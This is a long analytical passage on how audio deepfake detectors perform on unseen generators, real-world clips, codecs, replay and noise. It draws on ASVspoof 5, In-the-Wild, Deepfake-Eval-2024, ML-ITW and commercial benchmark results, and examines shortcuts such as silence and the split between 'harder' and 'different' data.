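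The likely reason is that the closed condition provided little real speech. A detector had to learn what genuine recordings sound like from 18,797 clips by 400 speakers, mixed with almost nine times as many fakes. A classifier built on wav2vec 2.0 or a similar model benefits from pretraining on far more real speech, so it is less likely to mistake an unusual voice or a cheap microphone for a sign of synthesis.

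Self-supervised features were not enough by themselves, though. *ASASVIcomtech* (Martín-Doñas, Roselló and colleagues, 2024), which describes T06's entry, reports results for one wav2vec 2.0 detector trained on different data. Trained on the 2019 challenge data, it had an EER of 11.79% on a sample of the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set. Adding an existing set of fakes, which other researchers had made by passing real recordings through four vocoders, lowered this to 8.75%. Training on the ASVspoof 5 training set instead gave 2.02%, and combining all the sources gave 1.23%. So the detector still needed training examples that resembled the test data, even though they came from different generators than the test fakes.

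During the challenge's practice phase, teams could submit up to four times a day and see their results on part of the evaluation set. One team's final system, which combined two detectors, had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.65% in that phase and 5.02% on the full evaluation set. A vendor who quoted the practice result would have understated the error almost eightfold. The EER of the team's closed-condition entry also rose, from 18.63% to 28.41%. Repeated testing lets a team pick whichever version happens to suit the practice data, and the full set may also have been harder.

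In the open condition, a pretrained model may have learned from the same recordings used to make the fakes, which would give it an unfair advantage. The organisers tried to prevent this by barring models trained on certain collections, such as LibriLight, that include speakers from the evaluation set. They still consider it unfair to compare systems that use pretrained models with those that don't. This matters less to someone choosing a detector, since a real product can use any model its developer can get.

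### Why the winner's scores were unusable as delivered

The open-condition winner, T45, accepted every fake at the preset threshold, which gave it a detection cost of 1.0. The second- and fourth-placed entries also had a cost of 1.0. In total, 15 of the 34 systems in the open-condition results, including T45, did no better at the preset threshold than having no detector.

Wang and colleagues published a fuller evaluation of the challenge in April 2026, in which they show how easily T45's scores could be repaired. The preset threshold of about −0.64 assumes that a score is a log-likelihood ratio, which is positive when the evidence favours real speech and negative when it favours a fake. T45's scores looked like probabilities between 0 and 1. The organisers converted each score *y* with the formula

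**log(y / (1 − y))**

and the costs fell dramatically. On the new scale, a threshold of −0.64 corresponds to a *y* of about 0.345, so the system would reject any clip with a lower original score. The conversion doesn't change the order of the clips, and the EER therefore stays at 2.59%.

A buyer who noticed this fault could fix it quickly. Calibration that suits the development data but not the new attacks is harder to fix. Martín-Doñas and colleagues calibrated their system on the development set. On the full evaluation set, its detection cost was 0.217 at the preset threshold, about 60% higher than the 0.135 that the best possible threshold would have given. The gap arose because the team had to choose the threshold before seeing the new fakes.

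### Which attacks are still hard to detect?

Older generators were sometimes harder to detect than newer ones. In the closed condition, Wang and colleagues found A19 the hardest attack to detect. It used MaryTTS, the same unit-selection system that had been hard to detect in 2015. Two of the easiest attacks to detect were recent zero-shot voice cloners. A developer who updates a detector only for the latest models could therefore leave it open to a system more than a decade old. But when detectors used pretrained models and outside data, A19 became one of the easiest attacks to detect.

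The hardest attack in the open condition was A28, the publicly released version of YourTTS. Martín-Doñas and colleagues had an EER of 16.10% on it, compared with 0.63% on A29, another ready-made zero-shot cloner. They had not seen this problem on A14, the YourTTS attack in the development set. They suggest that the two versions may have been configured differently. They had also measured unusually low speech quality in A14, which may have made it easy to detect. A detector that recognises one version of a generator may therefore miss another. This is a concern for the classifiers released with open models such as Tortoise and Bark, because anyone can retrain or modify those models.

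Compression made the hard attacks harder to detect. The same team's EER on A28 rose from 4.99% for uncompressed clips to 26.66% after compression with a narrowband version of Speex, a codec for internet calls. Across all attacks, its EER rose from 1.17% to 8.58% with the same codec. For entries in general, Wang and colleagues found that Encodec, alone or after MP3, was the most difficult condition. Neural codecs could also increase false positives, because they can leave traces in real speech that resemble those of a vocoder. For this reason, some participants questioned what should count as spoofed speech.

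Later systems have improved on these results without changing the pattern much. Farhadipour, Madikeri and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning*, report an EER of 3.60% over all attacks. It ranges from 0.48% on A29 to 7.74% on A28, but only from 2.88% to 4.48% across codecs. The 3.60% is not comparable with the challenge winner's 2.59% because it covers only the telephone part of the data, which excludes Encodec and MP3, and because the researchers trained their detector with all seven codecs in the test. They trained the detector itself on no speech other than the challenge data, but they built it on a model pretrained on 4.5 million hours of audio, so it belongs with the open-condition entries.

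Developers of commercial systems now report much lower errors. In *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested their company's detector on all 680,774 clips in the evaluation set for stand-alone detectors and found an EER of 0.14%. The detector missed 302 fakes, 146 of them from A28, the attack that gave the challenge entrants so much difficulty. It still caught 99.58% of the A28 clips, so that attack does leave detectable traces.

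However, this was not a blind test. The ASVspoof 5 data Wang and colleagues describe are now freely available, and developers have had about two years to study the attacks. Selvarajan and colleagues say they did no fine-tuning for the benchmark, which rules out the most direct way of fitting a detector to it. But their result can't show how the detector would have performed when these attacks were new, which is what a buyer worried about the next generator needs to know.

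### Do these results show poor generalisation?

The organisers think so, and their best evidence comes from a test they ran after the challenge. They invited the top five open-condition teams to run their detectors on data from earlier editions, and four agreed. Each test used 3,000 real and 3,000 fake clips. Wang and colleagues report the following EERs:

| Test data | Lowest of the four systems | Highest of the four systems |
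|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.30% | 4.33% |
| 2015 | 10.40% | 12.30% |
| 2019, logical access | 16.27% | 26.63% |
| 2021, logical access | 13.13% | 25.57% |
| 2021, deepfake track | 10.63% | 14.87% |

The 2015 row is the most surprising, because some of the best detectors of 2024 did far worse on these old fakes than the winner of the 2015 challenge, which had an average EER of 1.21%. The 2015 winner had the advantage of training on half of the attacks and on matching recordings.

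Detectors trained on older attacks also do worse on newer ones. Singh and colleagues trained a self-supervised detector on all six attacks in the 2019 training set. Its EER was 0.56% on the 2019 evaluation set, 3.04% on 2021 data and 25.43% on ASVspoof 5. Combining old and new training data helps only partly. The organisers trained another detector on different combinations of challenge data and tested it on 14 datasets. The best combination, 2015 with ASVspoof 5, still had a pooled EER of 12.65%, with EERs on individual datasets ranging from 1.55% to 25.88%.

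These comparisons are limited evidence about new generators because they don't isolate the effect of an unseen synthesis method. When a detector trained on audiobooks is tested on studio recordings, the real speech changes along with the fakes. The generators in the 2015 data were also much older than the ones in ASVspoof 5, so advances in synthesis can't explain why the 2024 detectors struggled with them. The results do show that detectors depend on the kind of recording they were trained on.

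ASVspoof 5 comes closer to isolating the effect of unseen synthesis methods, because the real speech in its training and evaluation sets comes from the same collection of audiobooks, and its results are more encouraging. The best open-condition entry had an EER of 2.59% on attacks that were all absent from the training set, many of which had been tuned to fool detectors. Martín-Doñas and colleagues' system was less accurate overall, but its EER was below 3% on 11 of the 16 attacks, all except A28 and the four that used the Malacopula filter. Good detectors can evidently recognise many generators they were not trained on, at least when the recordings resemble those in the training data.

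An average over 16 attacks still overstates security, because attackers don't pick generators at random. Anyone who discovers that A28 gets through will use it every time, so the relevant EER for this system would be 16.10% instead of 5.02%. The attacks also all date from 2024 or earlier, before ElevenLabs released v3 or v4, so even a perfect score on ASVspoof 5 wouldn't show whether a detector recognises the voices people can generate now.

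## Do detectors hold up on deepfakes from outside the benchmarks?

Researchers made the fakes in the ASVspoof challenges specifically for testing. Deepfakes online come from unknown generators and have often been edited, mixed with background music and compressed several times. Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022) introduced an early collection of such deepfakes, In-the-Wild, in *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* It contains 17.2 hours of fake speech and 20.7 hours of real speech by 58 English-speaking politicians and celebrities. The fakes came from 219 video and audio files openly presented as deepfakes, such as Donald Trump reading *Star Wars*. For each fake, the researchers looked for real recordings of the same person with similar background noise and emotion.

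When twelve detector designs trained on ASVspoof 2019 were tested on this collection, their error rates rose by about 200 to 1,000 percent, and many did no better than guessing. The best, a version of RawNet2, had an equal error rate (EER) of 33.9%. Adding the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set, which has 11 more synthesis methods, to its training data lowered this only to 33.1%.

Some detectors did much worse than chance. One had an EER of 91%, so it rated most real clips as more suspicious than most fakes. Reversing its scores would have given an EER of about 9%. Its scores evidently reflected a real difference between the two groups of clips, but a cue associated with fakes in studio recordings was associated with real speech in this collection. The fakes may therefore have differed from the training fakes without being harder to detect.

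In-the-Wild is now a fairly easy test. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) report in *ML-ITW* that a detector combining self-supervised features with AASIST, trained only on ASVspoof 2019, had an EER of 7.25% on it. The same design trained on a newer and more varied dataset reached 2.62%. Newer collections better show how detectors handle the fakes people share today.

### Deepfakes that people reported in 2024

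*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that includes 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages. Its material came from posts that X users had flagged and from submissions to TrueMedia.org, a non-profit that offered a free deepfake detection service, first to journalists and fact-checkers and later to the public. People often submitted a clip because they couldn't tell whether it was real, so the collection is probably harder to classify than a random sample of deepfakes.

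The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real clip. Perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Three open detectors had scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on ASVspoof 2019. On the new data, AASIST scored 0.43, RawNet2 0.53 and a detector with self-supervised features 0.58, an average drop of 48%. The detector with self-supervised features labelled every clip as fake, so it caught all the fakes but also flagged every real clip.

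Commercial detectors did much better. Chandra and colleagues tested eight audio models from companies that had partnered with TrueMedia.org, using the versions available in December 2024, and the companies didn't see the test data. The partners included Pindrop, Reality Defender, Hive and Hiya, but not ElevenLabs. The best audio model had an accuracy of 0.89 and an AUROC of 0.93. It caught 84% of the fakes, and 89% of the recordings it flagged were fake. These figures imply that it flagged roughly 7% of the real recordings. The contracts required anonymity, so a buyer can't find out which product this was.

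These scores probably overstate how well the commercial detectors perform because of how the researchers labelled the audio. They first looked for the original source of a clip or a report by professional fact-checkers. If that didn't resolve whether the clip was real, they labelled it as fake only if it had an audible sign of being fake, such as a wildly implausible statement, and at least two commercial detectors also called it fake. They excluded clips they couldn't label. A fake that had no traceable source and fooled most commercial detectors would therefore tend to drop out of the test. The researchers consider this a likely reason for the strong commercial results on audio.

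The researchers had a good reason for the rule, since a skilled human impersonator can also say implausible things, and that recording would be real speech. But the rule means that 0.89 is better read as an optimistic estimate for this collection. It is also below the 90% that the researchers regard as a minimum for trained analysts, which they infer from how rarely their own labellers disagreed. That comparison slightly favours the analysts, who could search the web for the original recording, while the detectors could only use the audio.

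### Social media clips in 14 languages

Li and colleagues at Wuhan University built ML-ITW, a dataset that covers more platforms and a wider range of languages than In-the-Wild. It contains 18,168 real and 6,361 fake clips of 180 public figures, from YouTube, TikTok, X, Facebook and three Chinese platforms. They accepted a clip as fake if the uploader said it was AI-generated or if its content clearly contradicted the speaker's known views or behavior. They checked the contradictory clips against verified speeches and left out doubtful cases.

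Eleven academic detectors had EERs between 40.5% and 50.0%. The detector with self-supervised features that had an EER of 7.25% on In-the-Wild and 0.15% on ASVspoof 2019 had an EER of 49.4% here. One of the eleven had an EER of 40.45% even on ASVspoof 2019, where detectors with similar features make almost no errors, so the researchers may not have had it working properly.

Detectors failed in English too, so language alone does not explain the errors. Li and colleagues report results by language for three detectors, whose EERs on English clips ranged from 33.7% to 45.8%. They also point to compression by the platforms and to generators missing from the detectors' training data. When they kept the design fixed and changed only the training set, the EER ranged from 49.4% with ASVspoof 2019 to 27.65% with SpoofCeleb, a dataset of celebrity speech. Even at 27.65%, a detector would misclassify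 more than a quarter of both real and fake clips, so it would be of little use to a moderator.

A commercial detector has since reached an EER of 11.05% on the same clips, which would be very unlikely if most of the labels were wrong. Some labels may still be wrong, since nobody can be sure how every clip on social media was made.

### Tests on recent generators

Deepfakes found in circulation rarely come with the name of the generator that made them. Three tests from 2026 instead used fakes from known and fairly recent systems. These tests are somewhat less realistic, but they show which generators produce fakes that are hard to detect.

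In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026), Hong, Jiang and colleagues at Hong Kong Polytechnic University and WeBank, a Chinese online bank, trained a detector on Mandarin speech from three open-source voice cloners. The detector's equal error rate (EER) was 0.83% on new speakers cloned with the same three systems and 24.84% on clips from eight other text-to-speech systems. The second test had only 326 clips, so its true EER could be several points higher or lower, but the thirtyfold difference is too large to be due to chance.

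UncovAI, a company that sells a detector, generated 12,000 clips of everyday dialogue with three newer open systems. Dia2 is built for live conversation, Maya1 uses a language model to predict audio codes, and MeloTTS is a small system that runs on ordinary processors. Singh, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models*, report these EERs for three open detectors:

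| Detector | Dia2 | Maya1 | MeloTTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-based | 27.20% | 35.95% | 17.05% |
| XLS-R-SLS | 7.07% | 17.60% | 27.10% |
| SSL-AASIST | 9.18% | 19.57% | 23.25% |

The detector that did worst on Dia2 and Maya1 did best on MeloTTS, so someone testing with a single generator could easily have picked the wrong product. With the threshold set strictly enough that only 1% of fakes got through, the detectors rejected between 16% and 85% of real speech, depending on the detector and the generator.

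UncovAI's own detector has F1 scores between 0.985 and 0.999 in the same paper. F1 combines the share of fakes caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The company doesn't report an EER for this detector or how much real speech it rejects at the strict setting, so readers can't compare it properly with the other three.

The third test used SONAR, a benchmark with 2,274 real clips and 6,803 fakes from nine systems, including OpenAI's text-to-speech and Meta's Voicebox. In *The Generalization Gap*, García Martínez-Echevarría, Palacios and colleagues (2026) trained four detectors on ASVspoof 2019 and tested them on SONAR. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracies on real and fake speech) between 0.49 and 0.51, about the same as random guessing.

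Ordinary accuracy would not have shown this. The detector with the highest accuracy, 0.707, caught about 90% of the fakes but also flagged 87.5% of the real clips. Labelling every clip as fake would have scored 0.75, because three quarters of the clips were fakes. Another detector flagged 83% of the real clips, and the remaining two missed most of the fakes.

This test is weak evidence about the best current detectors because the four models were small (0.3 to 12.5 million parameters) and followed designs from 2019 and 2020. It is better evidence about how a detector performs when it isn't updated as generators change.

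### How commercial detectors do on the leaderboards

Several newer systems are accurate on SONAR. *Speech DF Arena* (2025) describes an academic leaderboard that tests open and proprietary detectors on 14 datasets, including SONAR, In-the-Wild and several from the ASVspoof challenges. *Teffic-Audio* (2026), written by the makers of the proprietary detector of that name, reports its leaderboard accuracy as 99.7% on SONAR and 98.7% on In-the-Wild. On SONAR, VELMA-2, from the company Modulate, reaches 99.1%, and DF-Raptor, from the Swiss research institute Idiap, reaches 88.2%. The fakes in SONAR are therefore detectable, and the near-chance results from García Martínez-Echevarría and colleagues reflect their choice of detectors and training data.

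The leaderboard is still an imperfect guide to how detectors handle unfamiliar attacks. As with ASVspoof 5, developers can study the public data in advance, and a high average can hide a poor result on one dataset. DF-Raptor averages 92% across the 14 datasets but gets only 69% on one track of a 2022 detection challenge. After the first round, the leaderboard's founders concluded that many detectors do well on particular datasets but often do poorly on unseen ones.

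Podonos, a voice AI company, kept its benchmark's labels private to try to stop developers from tuning their detectors to the test. Its *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark* criticizes ASVspoof 2019 for predating ElevenLabs and most of today's cloning tools. The first run, in May 2026, compared four commercial systems with four open ones, according to Resemble AI's *Audio deepfake detection benchmark results how 8 systems performed in 2026*. Resemble came first, with Aurigin AI, another vendor, close behind. Biometric Update's *Aurigin AI shows top-tier audio deepfake detection accuracy in new benchmark* gives Aurigin's accuracy as 96.75%. By late October, the leaderboard had grown to 28 systems. Neural Defend led with 99.93%, and 13 systems were above 95%.

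Resemble's result is especially relevant to paired detectors because the company also sells voice cloning. Its detector also came first on another leaderboard, DFBench, where it correctly identified 98.9% of fakes and 94.4% of real clips. A company that makes voices can evidently also build a strong general detector, but wrongly flagging 5.6% of real clips would be far too many errors for screening ordinary calls.

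The Podonos test is less like real use than its private labels suggest. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) lists the test's speech sources as VCTK, LJ Speech and LibriTTS. All three contain people reading aloud, many in a studio or for an audiobook, and have been public for years, so a detector may well have been trained on the same recordings. The test also covers only English.

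Companies enter Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* by downloading the audio, running their detector on their own computers and emailing a file of predictions. Because the labels are private, a company can't check its answers in advance, but it could submit predictions that didn't come from the product it sells. It could also search the public collections for the real clips. There is no sign that any company did this, but a buyer who needs certainty would want the organiser to run the detector.

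Neural Defend has also published the clearest evidence of how much the choice of test matters. Selvarajan and colleagues tested the detector that had an EER of 0.14% on ASVspoof 5, unchanged, on nine other public datasets. On ML-ITW, its EER was 11.05%, and it caught 78.8% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the real clips. The company has an incentive to present its product well, so its report of a weak result is fairly credible.

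An EER of 11.05% is still far better than the 40% to 50% of the academic detectors. But the gap between open and commercial systems nearly closed on Deepfake-Eval-2024 when Chandra and colleagues trained open detectors on suitable data, so they suspect that the commercial lead comes mainly from better-chosen data.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't catch many of the fakes that Neural Defend's detector missed on ML-ITW. On a scale from 0 for real to 1 for fake, half of these missed fakes scored below 0.007. Sending clips with mid-range scores to a human reviewer would also miss most of them, because their scores were too close to 0.

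### Phone lines, loudspeakers and background noise

The results from Selvarajan and colleagues also show which kinds of audio cause trouble:

| Audio | Fakes caught | Real speech flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5, including phone channels | 99.94% | 0.16% |
| Recent voice cloners, original files | 99.84% | 0.06% |
| Recent voice cloners, replayed through a loudspeaker | 57.62% | 0.63% |
| YouTube speech, with fakes made by vocoders | 93.64% | 4.12% |
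| Social media clips in ML-ITW | 78.84% | 4.26% |

Phone compression alone did little to reduce the detector's accuracy. On ASVspoof 5, its EER was between 0.10% and 0.29% for the three narrowband codecs, including the version of Speex that had raised the EER of Martín-Doñas and colleagues' detector to 8.58%. This suggests that developers can make detectors largely robust to phone codecs, at least the ones they know about.

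Fakes are much harder to detect when someone plays them through a loudspeaker and records them again, because the room and the microphone blur the traces that the detector relies on. It caught only 44% of replayed fakes recorded from 50 centimetres away, and 38% of those recorded with wired earbuds. A victim who holds a second phone up to a suspicious call to record it can create the same problem. An attacker can also use replay by playing a clone into an ordinary handset, which requires no technical skill.

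Background noise can be just as damaging to a detector that hasn't trained on it. In Hong and colleagues' test, moderate noise raised the EER from 0.83% to 16.24%. Adding artificial noise and distortion to the training data lowered the EER on noisy clips to 2.55% and slightly improved performance on clean clips. Noise is a much easier problem than an unseen generator because a developer can simulate it without knowing which generator the attacker will use.

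Music remained a problem even for detectors trained on found deepfakes. Chandra and colleagues retrained three open detectors on part of Deepfake-Eval-2024 and examined their mistakes in 2,000 clips. Accuracy was about 18% lower on clips with background music, and the rate of missed fakes was about 26% higher. People who make deepfake videos often add music, so they may evade a detector without trying to. Newer tests account for such changes. *RADAR Challenge 2026*, for example, applies compression, noise and reverberation to both real and fake speech, so detectors can't use poor sound quality to tell them apart.

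Short clips give a detector less audio to analyze. Averaged over the configurations that Müller and colleagues tried, cutting the input to four seconds raised the EER from 9.85% to 18.89% on ASVspoof 2019 and from 60.10% to 67.25% on In-the-Wild. Clips in ML-ITW average about four seconds, so their length may explain part of the difficulty there. Monitoring a phone call is easier in this respect, because the detector can analyze more audio as the call continues.

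A longer recording doesn't make detection easier if only a few words are fake. Selvarajan and colleagues tested their detector on real sentences in which a synthetic voice had replaced some of the words. It caught 99.97% of clips that were entirely synthetic, 27% of those that were between a tenth and a quarter synthetic, and only 4% of those that were less than a tenth synthetic. The detector classifies each file as a whole, so the real speech outweighs the fake part. An edit that removes the word "not" or changes a sum of money could take up less than a tenth of a recording. To check a recording used as evidence in a dispute, a fact-checker would need a tool that examines it piece by piece.

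### Whose real speech gets flagged?

Detectors differ widely in how well they handle languages they weren't trained on. Hong and colleagues' detector, trained on Mandarin fakes, had EERs of only 3.48% and 4.59% on two English test sets from ASVspoof 2021. They credit its self-supervised features, which come from a model trained on 436,000 hours of speech in many languages. But Selvarajan and colleagues cite an academic detector, built for partly fake clips and trained on English, that had an EER of 0.29% in English and between 27% and 36% in seven other European languages.

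Results for languages with few samples are often too uncertain to use. One detector in Li and colleagues' test had an EER of 1.39% in Hebrew, but the dataset contains only 13 Hebrew fakes. Neural Defend's detector caught 97% of the Spanish fakes in ML-ITW and 23% of the Russian ones. The Russian figure is imprecise because it is based on only 44 fakes, but it is still low enough to worry about.

False positive rates also vary by language and platform. On one set of audiobook recordings, Neural Defend's detector flagged 22.3% of real Polish speech as fake, but no more than 4.4% in any of seven other languages. On ML-ITW, it flagged 12.8% of the real clips from the Chinese platform Bilibili, and these made up 546 of the 774 false positives in the whole test. A bank with mostly Polish customers would find this detector much less useful than its overall scores suggest, because it would often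 flag real customers as fake.

This unevenness extends beyond one company. El Kheir, Das and colleagues (2026) evaluated more than 400 models in *DeepFense* and found that many of the most accurate had severe biases related to audio quality and the speaker's gender. Poor audio quality often comes from a cheap phone or a noisy home, so people with less money may face more false accusations.

As with the bank's calls, false alarms affect many real speakers when fakes are rare. If a platform screened a million clips, 1,000 of them fake, a detector that performed as Neural Defend's did on ML-ITW would catch about 790 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 42,600 real recordings.

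Many tests can't show whether a detector wrongly flags real speakers from a particular group, because they include no real speech from that group. Neural Defend's detector missed only 17 of 741,594 fakes in Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Telugu, but the dataset includes no real recordings, so a detector that flagged every recording in those languages would have had a perfect score.

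## Why does a detector fail on a generator it has not met?

Developers train a detector by giving it clips labelled real or fake and adjusting it until its scores separate the two groups. The detector can use any consistent difference between the groups, even one unrelated to how a generator makes speech. It can therefore do well on one collection of fakes by relying on cues that a new generator's output lacks.

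### Silence as a shortcut

Researchers call this kind of accidental cue a shortcut, and the best-documented one is silence. Real recordings in the ASVspoof 2019 data have more silence at the beginning and end than most of the fakes do. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, explain that developers usually trim silence from a TTS system's training recordings, so its output contains little silence.

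A small network trained only on the length of each clip's opening silence had an equal error rate (EER) of 15.1% on the evaluation set. A conventional detector trained on complete clips had an EER of 7.35%, but trimming the silence from the test clips raised it to 35.32%.

Most attacks in that evaluation set are missing from the training data, so the silence network appeared to detect unseen synthesis methods well. It did worse on the development set (31.09%), which contains the same attacks as the training data, because fewer of those attacks have telltale short silences. Some of the low error rates on ASVspoof 2019 may therefore reflect how people prepared the files.

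Silence can also be legitimate evidence, since a real pause contains faint background noise that a generator may not reproduce. The length of a silence is much less reliable. A detector that had learned from ASVspoof 2019 to treat a long opening silence as a sign of real speech would be misled by FakeAVCeleb, a collection of fake celebrity videos. *DeepFake Doctor* (2025) reports that clips with fake audio in that collection begin with a short silence that the real ones lack.

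Pretraining on large amounts of real speech doesn't remove the shortcut. In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, Elabid and Arar (2026) trained a small classifier on the output of each of the 12 layers of WavLM, a self-supervised model that they left unchanged. When they trimmed silence from only the test clips, the EER rose by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer.

More training data may not remove this shortcut either. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) added four seconds of silence to the start of each fake. This raised the detection cost from 0.004 to about 0.26 for a detector trained on ASVspoof 2019, and from 0.006 to about 0.10 for one also trained on ASVspoof 5. The extra data made the increase smaller but did not remove the shortcut, because the ASVspoof 5 training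 clips have a similar imbalance in their silences.

Rubio and colleagues also trained a detector on clips with randomly trimmed silence, added noise and other changes. When they added silence to the fakes, its cost rose by only about half, from 0.203 to about 0.30, but that was no better than the first detector at its worst. On the ASVspoof 2021 phone data, its cost was 0.442, compared with 0.302 for the detector that used the shortcut. A developer who removes a shortcut may therefore have to publish a worse benchmark score.

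Detectors with similar error rates can rely on different cues. Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, studied three detectors built on the same self-supervised model, with equal error rates between 3.98% and 5.26% on ASVspoof 5. They traced which moments in 100 recordings most influenced the scores. The detector with an AASIST classifier responded mainly to pauses and background sound. Another responded to individual speech sounds such as "s", and the third to word endings and missing frequency bands.

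The researchers then altered how the detectors represented pauses, so that every pause resembled a typical real one. At its usual threshold, the AASIST detector accepted 99.99% of fakes, while the detector that relied on speech sounds accepted 5.5%. Yet the AASIST detector's EER rose only from 4.06% to 5.08%. Like the ASVspoof 5 winner, it still ranked clips well, but its usual threshold no longer worked.

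### Traces of the waveform generator

Other cues do come from synthesis, but often only from the vocoder or codec that produces the final waveform. Cuccovillo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection* that most trained detectors recognise whether a neural network produced the waveform, which is not quite the same as recognising synthetic speech.

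Researchers passed the real recordings in ASVspoof 2019 through several neural codecs and left the fakes unchanged. The words and speakers were still real, but recent self-supervised detectors became much less accurate with every codec except one. If phone apps adopt neural codecs for ordinary calls, detectors like these could flag many real callers as fake.

These traces also differ from one waveform generator to another. In earlier work that Cuccovillo and colleagues review, a detector trained on the output of several vocoders rarely flagged speech from a vocoder it hadn't trained on. In another experiment, a very simple statistical model recognised neural codecs it had trained on from their high frequencies about as well as deep networks, but both failed on data from outside the training collection.

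The vocoder isn't always the main source of evidence, though. In *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems*, Shin, Jung and colleagues (2026) separated the two stages of F5-TTS, an open voice cloner whose acoustic model produces a mel spectrogram and passes it to a vocoder. They ran spectrograms of real audiobook recordings through the vocoder alone, then ran the complete system. The table gives the EERs of one self-supervised detector.

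| What the detector had to tell from real speech | EER |
|---|---|
| Real spectrogram, rebuilt by the vocoder BigVGAN | 38.00% |
| Real spectrogram, rebuilt by the vocoder Vocos | 12.00% |
| F5-TTS spectrogram, rebuilt by BigVGAN | 15.46% |

Vocos alone left clear traces, but BigVGAN alone left few that the detector could use. With BigVGAN, most of the evidence appeared only when the acoustic model had generated the spectrogram. That evidence could include unnatural rhythm or intonation as well as artefacts, since the experiment didn't separate them. Cuccovillo and colleagues' argument therefore holds better for some vocoders than for others.

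Replacing either component can remove cues that an existing detector relies on. Sun and colleagues add that recent generators based on diffusion or on codec language models leave fewer low-level artefacts. If so, detectors might be failing because new fakes are harder to detect as well as unfamiliar.

### Are new fakes harder to detect, or only different?

Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Harder or Different?*, devised a way to separate these explanations. In words, it is:

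**loss on new data = (new data harder in itself) + (new data different from the training data)**

To measure the two parts, they trained one copy of a detector on the old data and another on the new data. Write E(old→new) for the EER of a detector trained on the old data and tested on the new. Then:

**E(old→new) − E(old→old) = [E(new→new) − E(old→old)] + [E(old→new) − E(new→new)]**

The first bracket compares two detectors that each had suitable training data. If the new fakes are harder to detect, even the copy trained on them will have a higher error rate. The second bracket is the penalty for training on the wrong data. The equation is always true because E(new→new) cancels out on the right, so the finding is the size of each bracket.

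For RawNet2, with ASVspoof 2019 as the old data and the In-the-Wild collection as the new, the result in percentage points was:

**40.6 = −6.4 + 47.0**

RawNet2, trained on ASVspoof 2019, had an EER 40.6 points higher on In-the-Wild than on held-out ASVspoof 2019 clips. A copy trained on In-the-Wild had an EER on that collection 6.4 points lower than the original's on ASVspoof 2019, but this difference varied by about 7 points over five runs, so it is safer to treat it as roughly zero. The internet deepfakes were therefore about as easy to detect or, if anything, slightly easier, and the mismatch in training data explains the whole loss.

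The table shows similar results for RawNet2 and for a detector with self-supervised features. All figures are in percentage points, and some sums are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| New test data | Detector | Total loss | Harder | Different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-Wild | RawNet2 | 40.6 | −6.4 | 47.0 |
| In-the-Wild | Self-supervised | 30.3 | 0.1 | 30.2 |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake track | RawNet2 | 18.1 | −2.2 | 20.3 |
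| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake track | Self-supervised | 14.2 | 0.1 | 14.0 |
| ASVspoof 2021, logical access | RawNet2 | 15.3 | −0.6 | 15.9 |
| ASVspoof 2021, logical access | Self-supervised | 11.8 | 0.6 | 11.2 |
| ASVspoof 2019 clips cut to 0.25 seconds | RawNet2 | 33.4 | 30.4 | 3.0 |
| ASVspoof 2019 clips cut to 0.25 seconds | Self-supervised | 23.1 | 11.8 | 11.2 |

The quarter-second clips are a useful check on the method. They contain very little evidence, and the method rates them as harder, so it could also have found hardness in the other test data if there had been much of it. Silence can't explain the results either, because the researchers trimmed it from all the clips.

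The logical access rows are more surprising because that track reused the 2019 generators over phone and internet lines, yet nearly all the loss still came from difference. A detector can evidently fail on a familiar generator if the recording is sent over an unfamiliar channel. "Different" therefore covers much more than the generator. The In-the-Wild clips also have different speakers, microphones and background sounds, and the 47.0 points don't show how much each contributed.

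The data split may also have made the new clips look too easy. The researchers used 80% of each collection for training and the rest for testing. The fakes in In-the-Wild came from only 219 files, so a random split would put clips from the same file in both sets. A detector might then recognise the background of a particular video instead of signs of synthesis. This would underestimate the "harder" part and overestimate the "different" part, although it is unlikely to account for all 47 points.

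### What a paired detector's score can tell a buyer

When a developer tests a paired detector on its own generator, the result corresponds to E(old→old) in the equation. That result can be excellent and may well be honest, but failure on another generator depends mostly on the "different" part, which a test on only one generator can't measure.

Shin and colleagues tested a situation much like that of a developer with a paired detector. They trained the acoustic model of F5-TTS further without using any of the detectors they later tested. Speech quality stayed about the same, but the EER of the self-supervised detector rose from 15.46% to 19.42%. When they retrained the detector on the updated generator's speech, its EER on that speech fell to 1.71%. The updated fakes were different, but they still contained plenty of evidence for a detector trained on examples of them.

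The retrained detector's EER on the original version of F5-TTS also fell, from 15.46% to 1.42%, although the added training data included no speech from that version. On In-the-Wild, which contains speech from many unknown generators, its EER rose from 7.46% to 10.66%. Training on one generator therefore improved detection of a closely related one but slightly worsened it for unfamiliar generators. This may not hold for other systems, because the experiment covered one generator and retrained one type of detector.

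The same reasoning applies when the unfamiliar generator comes from the company that made the detector, as with ElevenLabs' classifier and its v3 model. We can't tell from the company's warning whether v3 speech is harder to detect. To find out, someone would have to train the classifier on v3 and publish the result.

### Coverage debt

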